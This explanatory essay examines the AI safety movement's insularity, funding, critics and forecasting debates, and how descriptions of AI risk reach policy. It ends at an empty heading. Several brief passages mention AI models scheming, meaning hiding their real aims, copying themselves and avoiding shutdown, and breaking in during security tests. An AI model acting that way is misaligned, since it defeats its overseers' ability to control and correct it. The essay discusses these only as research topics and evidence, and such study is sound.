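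A 2017 experiment by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola suggests that deference is harmful when a group relies on one person who is wrong. Participants made numerical estimates, saw other people's and revised their own. The group's average became more accurate when everybody had equal influence. When one person sat at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's guess, which helped only if the guess was good. Some in the movement try to avoid deference. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project, asked researchers to answer from their own understanding rather than other people's opinions, and to name the community's big mistakes.

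Much of the movement's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI in roughly the two years from January 2024, according to Transformer, which says Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Universities and governments had little interest in the subject for years, so without such donors much of the research would not exist. But researchers who depend on a few funders have a reason to study what those funders find promising. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the leaders of Anthropic and grantmakers close to them. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a less critical explanation, citing free pizza, students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

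Hendrycks's charge concerns which subjects get studied. It is harder to show that funding changes what researchers conclude. Inside the AI companies, some of the pressure favours optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

People in the movement also admire those who change their minds in public, as Yudkowsky did about building superintelligence and Daniel Kokotajlo has done repeatedly about when advanced AI will arrive. This is probably a healthy norm, since Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that forecasters who revised often and in small steps were more accurate. The Future Fund tried to pay for such changes of mind. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's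 basic assumptions about AI. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy planned a similar contest for 2023.

Still, an audience can reward some changes of mind more than others. On a forum full of worried people, a former sceptic may get a warmer welcome than someone who has stopped worrying. None of these sources measures whether that happens, though counting the votes on such posts would be an easy way to find out.

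### A hundred opinions that count as three

Selection, shared reading and deference can all lead people to make the same mistakes. There is a simple formula for how much this matters. Suppose *n* people each estimate something, and their errors all have variance σ² and correlate with one another at *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* people with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

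*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.3, 100 people therefore carry the weight of 100/30.7, or about 3.3 independent opinions.

| Number of people | Weight at *r* = 0 | Weight at *r* = 0.1 | Weight at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The weight never exceeds 1/*r*, however many people join. At *r* = 0.3, going from 100 members to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Adding a second community would help far more. If the 100 people came instead from two groups of 50, and the errors in one group were unrelated to those in the other, they would count as about 6.4 independent people.

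Nobody has measured *r* for opinions about AI risk, and 0.3 is only an example. People can also agree without sharing errors, as when two astronomers observe the same planet through separate telescopes. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to collect many forecasts on questions that have since been settled and check how often the forecasters erred in the same direction.

A group can still be right when the formula discounts its agreement. If everyone in an office reads the time off the same wall clock, their agreement is worth about one opinion, but the clock may well be right. Someone who discounts the movement's agreement from 100 opinions to 3.3 should move back towards what she would have believed without it, which isn't necessarily that the danger is small. The discount applies only to taking people's word for something, so it doesn't make an argument about how AI systems acquire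 their aims any stronger or weaker.

People can become more confident in an opinion even as their agreement becomes weaker evidence for it. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich gave numerical answers to factual questions. When students saw one another's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

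Surveys of machine-learning researchers deserve attention because most of these researchers don't belong to the movement. In 2023, those who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. The researchers' errors may still correlate with the movement's, because both groups read the same newspapers, but probably less than the errors of two movement members who share an office.

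### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres (2024) published a much more hostile account of the movement's origins, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes of improving human beings with technology, spreading new kinds of minds through space, and creating a superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong.

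They argue that these ideologies explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation. Their moral objection is that the goal comes from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century programme of breeding supposedly better people, and that the racism and contempt for disabled people in eugenics persist in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that talk of "safety" helps that movement avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, and to stop trying to build a machine that does everything.

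The historical argument is partly right, as the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI shows. But Torres goes too far in saying that without these ideologies we "almost certainly" wouldn't be talking about AGI. Wiener was worrying about machines that outgrow their designers decades before the Extropian movement began, and companies would presumably have seen the commercial value of a machine able to do most jobs.

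The link with eugenics is also real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. Transformer notes that LessWrong hosts posts about "techno-eugenics". But an idea's origins don't discredit it by themselves. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient used in the formula above, were committed eugenicists. Gebru and Torres need to show that the prejudice affects particular present-day systems or decisions. Their advice to build narrow, testable systems is sensible regardless of this history.

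Torres also points out that some longtermist writers count our "posthuman" descendants as part of humanity, so Homo sapiens could disappear without what they call extinction. Some would call it an existential catastrophe if people survived comfortably but never became anything more. Voters who hear "existential risk" probably don't have these meanings in mind. The point doesn't apply to the one-sentence statement of 2023, though, which simply used the word "extinction" and had many signatories with no connection to transhumanism.

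Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and Marc Andreessen wants it accelerated, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. An outsider can miss these shared assumptions, much as Americans forget how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one idea in the bundle as accepting all of them. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

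Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI may cause extinction within 30 years will put AI first, whether or not she cares about people a million years from now. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the attack on longtermism. Brennan is less convincing about Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists did condemn his fraud, but only after it came out, so their condemnation shows little about whether the movement's ideas had encouraged him to take reckless risks.

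### Is it a cult?

Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of AI safety as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt called the movement's members doomsday cultists.

A careful version of this charge is that social pressure can lead people in the movement to persuade themselves of a great deal, without a malicious leader or anyone lying to them. Transformer reports that some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and talk online exclusively to one another. The community is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and the people they fund may work in the same building. In its most insular parts, a member who stops believing in the danger could lose her job, her home and most of her friends within a month. Members may also believe that the world has only a few years left,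 which makes time spent on doubt seem hard to justify.

A few small groups on the movement's fringe went badly wrong. The worst case is the so-called Zizians, a breakaway group with some members facing murder charges. In 2025 Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, published an essay asking why the community had produced so many cults. Brennan's answer was partly that the community's founding texts seem to promise readers a way of thinking that will let them save the world, which attracts people who badly want to be told how.

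Unlike cults, which usually forbid doubt and cut members off from critics, the AI safety movement argues in public about nearly everything, including whether to work at AI companies or try to close them down. Transformer published a long critique of the movement's insularity while getting most of its money from the movement's largest funder. The campaign group PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned a 2026 attack by someone whom Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes as motivated by "doomer" writings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were already famous for other work when they joined in the warnings about AI. In response to the comparison with religion, Brennan argues that atheists have long found meaning in improving this world and that doing so together isn't sinister.

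On this evidence, the movement is insular but isn't a cult, although the word fits a few small groups. A good deal of the criticism from within also takes the danger for granted and is only about how to recruit or persuade better. There would be better evidence that the movement is open to dissent if respected members argued that the danger is small and kept their friends and funding.

In a 2025 paper, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who badly wanted the apes to talk had read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same danger in the insular field of scheming research, where a small, overlapping set of authors already expects AI to go rogue. They want stricter experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

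Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes the successes of AI researchers' activism towards employers and governments partly to a coherent shared culture and partly to the scarcity of their skills. Solidarity helps people win a campaign, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the campaign is right.

### The other camps

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two research communities are. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, both lower than the overall figure, presumably because they count work with people who belong to neither community exclusively.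 Only 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

The paper's word "schism" is a little strong, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The study also sorted papers by keywords and left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the movement publishes, so its "safety" category includes many researchers who have never read LessWrong. But it does show that insularity isn't limited to the people who warn about extinction.

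The ethics critics also have founding texts, including *Stochastic Parrots* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, and foundation funding. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. People who share the critics' outlook edited the issue of *First Monday* that carried both Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper, and they told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another. One of the editors, Jacob Metcalf, was "a little proud" of this "supportive" process, and explained that earlier reviewers had rejected such work for being too negative about the computing community. That may be true, but it meant that people with a shared outlook checked one another's work. AI safety researchers who avoid traditional venues tend to give more practical reasons, such as the slowness of conferences, according to Transformer, but their work is also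 largely checked by people who share their outlook.

The critics' language can be as absolute as any doomer's. Torres called the TESCREAL vision a kind of tyranny and its supporters "pro-extinctionists" in the ordinary sense of the word. Torres also said that even the most extreme doomers want AGI as soon as possible and only worry that we aren't ready. That doesn't fit Yudkowsky well, since he campaigns for a ban. The four people in the conversation broadly agreed with each other, and nobody objected.

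*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's accelerationist manifesto with statements by MIRI and DAIR. It finds that Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and treats success in the market as a sign of moral worth. The study covers only one text per camp, so it can't show how typical the manifesto is. The accelerationists' most obvious backers are venture capital firms such as Andreessen's own, which invest in AI companies. Accelerationists also tend to know one another, and they too can lose friends and income by changing their minds.

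| | AI safety movement | AI ethics critics | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding texts | *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays | *Stochastic Parrots*, *Algorithms of Oppression* | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* |
| Patrons | Coefficient Giving and other donors close to effective altruism | Universities, the Ford and MacArthur foundations | Venture capital firms |
| Words for outsiders or opponents | "Normies" | "TESCREALists", "extinctionists" | "Luddites", "communists" |

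Metcalf argued that his side lacks the money, attention and coherence of its opponents. If so, the ethics critics' errors may be more varied than the movement's, and 100 critics may count for more than 3.3 independent opinions. Investors in the same few companies probably count for less than their number suggests, even when they disagree with Yudkowsky completely.

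## Why experts on AI risk rarely persuade each other

An insular group can test its beliefs by arguing with well-informed outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged such debates about AI risk in 2022 and 2023. Participants spent weeks or months on each one, and hardly anyone adopted the other side's view.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The experts came from several fields, and 32 specialised in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two group sizes, but that can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction.

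Participants made forecasts, gave their reasons in writing and revised both in teams. The institute could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for distant events it used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and closer guesses scored better. The institute also gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast well. The table shows each group's final median.

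| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction: fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts gave human extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and that neither group materially changed the other's estimate in four months of discussion.

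They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence like ideal statisticians, but is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

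The first of these facts is weak evidence for their explanation, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimate is stronger evidence, since people who mostly talk to others who share their worry would be likely to make that mistake. Superforecasters were better at guessing other people's answers, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group. The two sides were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

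Some participants had simpler explanations. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another thought effort had faded by the time superforecasters and experts met, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Selection could also matter, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not a neutral sample of their professions.

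Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, quotes his account. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the usual hype, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look at it closely. His main success was with a man who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematics for this, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. The man probably had other doubts of the same kind that never came up.

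The tournament's results persuaded Alexander a little. After reading them, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%, which he said was as low as he could make himself go. He moved because of who disagreed with him, but their arguments, as McCluskey reported them, made him less inclined to defer to them.

The superforecasters were less worried than the experts only partly because they didn't expect very powerful AI. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. But the tournament had no question about superintelligence, as Alexander points out, so a superforecaster could accept AGI while picturing something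 much weaker than what the experts feared.

### The questions that have resolved

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual result on each of four tests.

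| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition-style mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The actual ratio is much lower, because models that are good at competition problems tend to be good at the Olympiad too, but the experts were still clearly better at predicting how fast AI would improve.

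Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also less accurate. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

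The most relevant result for the dispute about extinction is that participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This is a rather crude test, though, because the accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. A comparison using only the AI questions would be more informative, even though there are very few of them. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

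### Eight weeks on a single question

If the tournament failed because people had too many questions and too little conversation, a smaller, more intense project should have worked better. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree.

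The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

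"Existential catastrophe" here meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition of existential risk, which would also include a future in which machines take permanent control and keep eight billion people comfortable.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
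|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Much of the fall in the concerned group's estimates was not a concession to the sceptics. Six of the group lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%, and eight weeks of argument moved them by the equivalent of a ratio of about 1.2.

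Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out that group's own first argument, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

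The omission matters because a long disaster scenario is improbable only when its steps' probabilities are multiplied together. If survival requires the long chain of events instead, the same multiplication makes survival improbable. Both groups can multiply correctly and still disagree completely, because they disagree about which outcome happens by default.

The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader asked whether they trusted such arguments in general or only on this subject, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, since there is no precedent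 to point to. That seems to explain why the concerned side argues as it does, but it doesn't make long theoretical arguments about the future more reliable, and such arguments have a poor record.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

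The sceptics expected capable AI this century, but thought it would take about another three and a half centuries to take over. The project did not explain why they expected such a long interval, and of the questions it left open, this is probably the most useful to answer.

Opponents in other fields seem to change their minds more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those projects usually run a new experiment, but nobody could run one to test predictions about the year 2100. The institute had also picked its 22 people because they disagreed strongly, which presumably made them harder to persuade than most. At the Harvard event in 2026, the people whose estimates jumped were the newcomers.

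### Which answers would change their minds

The 22 participants also had to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The institute wanted cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030, so that people could learn something before 2100.

In one example from Rosenberg and colleagues' report, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event. Her estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these figures must average 25%, because if she expected her estimate to fall on average, she should lower it now. In the example for a sceptic, the estimate starts at 1% and moves to 3.37% or 0.41%. A question of this quality is worth between 5% and 10% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a question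 that good.

The same rule shows why no single question could have closed the gap. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% thought there was a 5% chance of a discovery that would bring her up to 20%. That possibility alone would require her present estimate to be at least 1%, about eight times what it is. To be consistent, she can think there is at most a 0.6% chance that she will ever reach 20%. The rule restricts the concerned much less, since someone at 20% can consistently think she will probably end up near zero. Anyone with a very low estimate of a risk must therefore think, however open-minded she is, that she will almost certainly never be persuaded otherwise.

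| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Would learn most from | Development of lethal technologies; demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways | Progress or failure in alignment and alignment research |
| Would learn from a finding by METR or a similar group that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | More worried if it happens by 2030 | Less worried if it doesn't |
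| Would learn little from | Near-term economic effects, progress on many capabilities | The same |

The METR question was among the best they found for bringing the groups together, and its answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Other questions would push people further apart. The last row is surprising because the participants didn't think AI's effect on the economy or its latest test scores would tell them much about extinction, even though people argue constantly about both.

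Some of what the sceptics asked to see has arguably begun to happen, with the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026. But a sceptic could fairly say that a break-in during a security test isn't a bid for power, and the concerned could answer that nobody in 2023 had excluded security tests. Writing down a crux in advance is useful only if it is worded tightly enough to prevent an argument over whether it has been met. It would be well worth asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

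### What they actually disagree about

Bringing opponents together is slow and expensive. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried instead to locate disagreements in what people had already said in public. They used episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often about AI.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each extracted a guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models also added any premise that the guest hadn't stated but the argument needed to make sense, then sorted every premise into one of five types.

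| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves (Yampolskiy) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy, unstated) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
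| Evaluative | Real human contact is preferable (the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, on AI companions) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence for ever means building a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) | about 5% | about 4% |

The percentages concern existential risk. Koçak and colleagues calculated them by pairing every optimistic conclusion on the subject with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which produced 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as real conflicts, then searched them for the premises that clashed. A *root* disagreement would remain even if the others were settled, while the disagreements that depend on it would disappear once it was resolved.

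Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, are an example. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that guaranteeing permanent safety is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models identified three root disagreements. The first, a forecast, was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements depended on it. The second, a causal question, was whether a large population of good AI systems could make failures recoverable. The third, which the models classed as factual, was whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

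Across the debate about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of root disagreements but only about two-fifths of premises. Their share of root disagreements exceeded their share of premises by 11.5 percentage points for causal claims (95% margin roughly 6 to 17) and 15 points for forecasts (11 to 19). Guests talked a great deal about the present state of the technology but seldom contradicted one another about it. The debate about jobs showed a similar pattern, with forecasts alone accounting for nearly half of the root disagreements. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, about a third of the disagreements were over values, though there were so few conclusions to compare that this could have been chance.

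### Values, tribe and forecasts

Koçak and colleagues' results count against at least the simple form of the common view that the dispute over AI risk is really about values. Only 11.1% of root disagreements about existential risk were over values, though value premises made up a larger share of what people said. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be terrible. Another common view is that people simply believe what their side believes.

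But almost everybody thinks that, so values matter little in a debate about whether extinction will happen. They matter more when people discuss what to do about a risk. In one of the study's examples, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, and the other two are about whether the change is desirable on balance and whether governments need to act urgently.

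The example of LeCun and Yampolskiy may also involve a disagreement about values. A person could consistently believe that the risks are manageable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which is roughly how most people think about aviation. The two men may differ partly in how much safety they demand before going ahead, which the models didn't list among the roots of the disagreement. The models also labelled as "factual" a question about whether past countermeasures tell us anything about superintelligence, which sounds more like a causal claim or a forecast. If that mistake is typical, the true share of disagreement about present facts is even lower than 19%.

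Koçak and colleagues checked the models' work. Two human reviewers read 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. That is reassuring about the extraction, but deciding which type a disagreement belongs to, or which one is the root, takes more judgement than spotting an invented premise. Unstated premises are especially difficult, and the models inferred 42.5% of the value premises.

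The corpus also leaves out most of the people AI already harms and many of those who speak for them, because Fridman chooses guests who can talk for hours about technology. The pairs also mix statements from different years. Dalio appeared in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, more than three years later. A guest who said in 2018 that superintelligence was nowhere in sight may conflict with one who said in 2025 that it was close, even if the two would have agreed on the same day. This could explain some of the disagreement over forecasts, and pairing only interviews from the same year would be an easy way to check.

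Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their conclusion. It provides some support, because eight weeks of discussion gave hidden values plenty of time to emerge. But the institute had asked participants for a probability, which leads people to argue mostly about what is probable rather than about their values.

Neither study rules out the possibility that experts adopt the views of their group. The reasons a guest gives in an interview may not be the ones that convinced him. Someone can hold a causal belief because everyone he respects holds it, and still defend it with excellent causal arguments. Koçak and colleagues are careful not to make claims about why people argue as they do.

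Some results from the forecasting projects hint that more than argument shapes people's estimates. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, although the arguments about these have little in common. This suggests that a general sense of how dangerous the world is influences their estimates. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. That is a sensible way to learn, but if everyone waits for a colleague to move first, the group will respond slowly to evidence that each member can already see.

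The two sides were closer on what to do than on probabilities. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. A sceptic in the later project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even a 0.12% chance of everybody dying amounts to about ten million deaths on average. That justifies a good deal of research, but someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% will still disagree about whether to stop building AI.

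## How descriptions of AI risk enter news coverage and policy

Politicians mostly encounter arguments about AI risk as a phrase in a briefing, a headline or another politician's speech, and the wording tends to change as people repeat it. Few can spend 80 hours on the arguments, as the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did.

### One sentence in Strasbourg

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about the risk of extinction from AI to the European Parliament word for word. She added that AI was advancing faster than even its developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

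Her proposals were much milder than the quotation. She wanted Parliament and the member states to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. She called for a global panel on AI like the one on climate change, and for voluntary commitments by companies. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. None of these measures was specific to extinction, and access to the supercomputers would speed up AI development. Her stated "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a human-centric, transparent and responsible way.

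News services emphasized different parts of the speech. The Italian agency ANSA (2023) led with the global panel and reported that experts had warned of "the urgent need" to reduce the risk of extinction. The experts' statement doesn't contain the word "urgent" or any date, and ANSA's sentence left out its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Mangin covered the speech for Agence Europe, a news service on the EU institutions, under a headline about supercomputers, and noted that negotiators would next meet on the AI Act on 2 October.

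Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI escaping human control, cite the speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is "creating political lock-in effects". Lock-in happens when early commitments to one picture of the future make other policies hard to choose later, because investments need to pay off and politicians need to keep promises. Their other examples include Yoshua Bengio's appointment to chair one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes.

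These examples show that people who warn about extinction had access to power, which is a weaker claim than a lock-in. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues also say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is odd because Andreessen is hostile to slowing AI down.

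The laws themselves are better evidence. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act included no special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. The final version does, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control, alongside harmful bias. Committees of the European Parliament had backed duties for such models in May 2023, before the extinction statement came out, so the idea can't have originated in von der Leyen's speech. The fears behind the statement may still have influenced the final wording.

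A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Campaigners had started by warning of human extinction, but the law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### Stories that governments plan around

Scholars call the visions of the future that guide such choices *sociotechnical imaginaries*. Sheila Jasanoff defined one in 2015 as a vision of a desirable future that many people share, that institutions keep alive, and that depends on science and technology. It is a future that a society has begun to plan and budget for.

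Oldenburg and Papyshev applied the idea to AI risk, which stretches it a little, since nobody desires extinction. They compared the futures that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR envision, including who wins and loses, the role of technology, and how much choice people have. MIRI wants governments to coordinate on a global "off switch". Andreessen wants governments not to interfere with markets. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and to be free to refuse it altogether.

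Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that MIRI, DAIR and Andreessen all describe the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt their remedies. MIRI expects catastrophe by default, DAIR expects deeper inequality, and Andreessen expects abundance as long as nobody interferes. The two researchers call this determinism and worry that it leaves governments with too few options to consider.

The finding is useful, but a conditional warning isn't determinism. The criticism applies only if the speaker also denies, without good reason, that any other remedy would work. MIRI comes fairly close to doing that.

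Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in policies. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which they take as a sign of a belief that more computing means more danger. The threshold might equally have been a convenient point at which to start asking questions. The two researchers say they don't know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route. They show that manifestos and laws resemble each other, but not that one led to the other. A researcher could learn more by comparing successive drafts of a law with the submissions received between them.

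### What newspapers print

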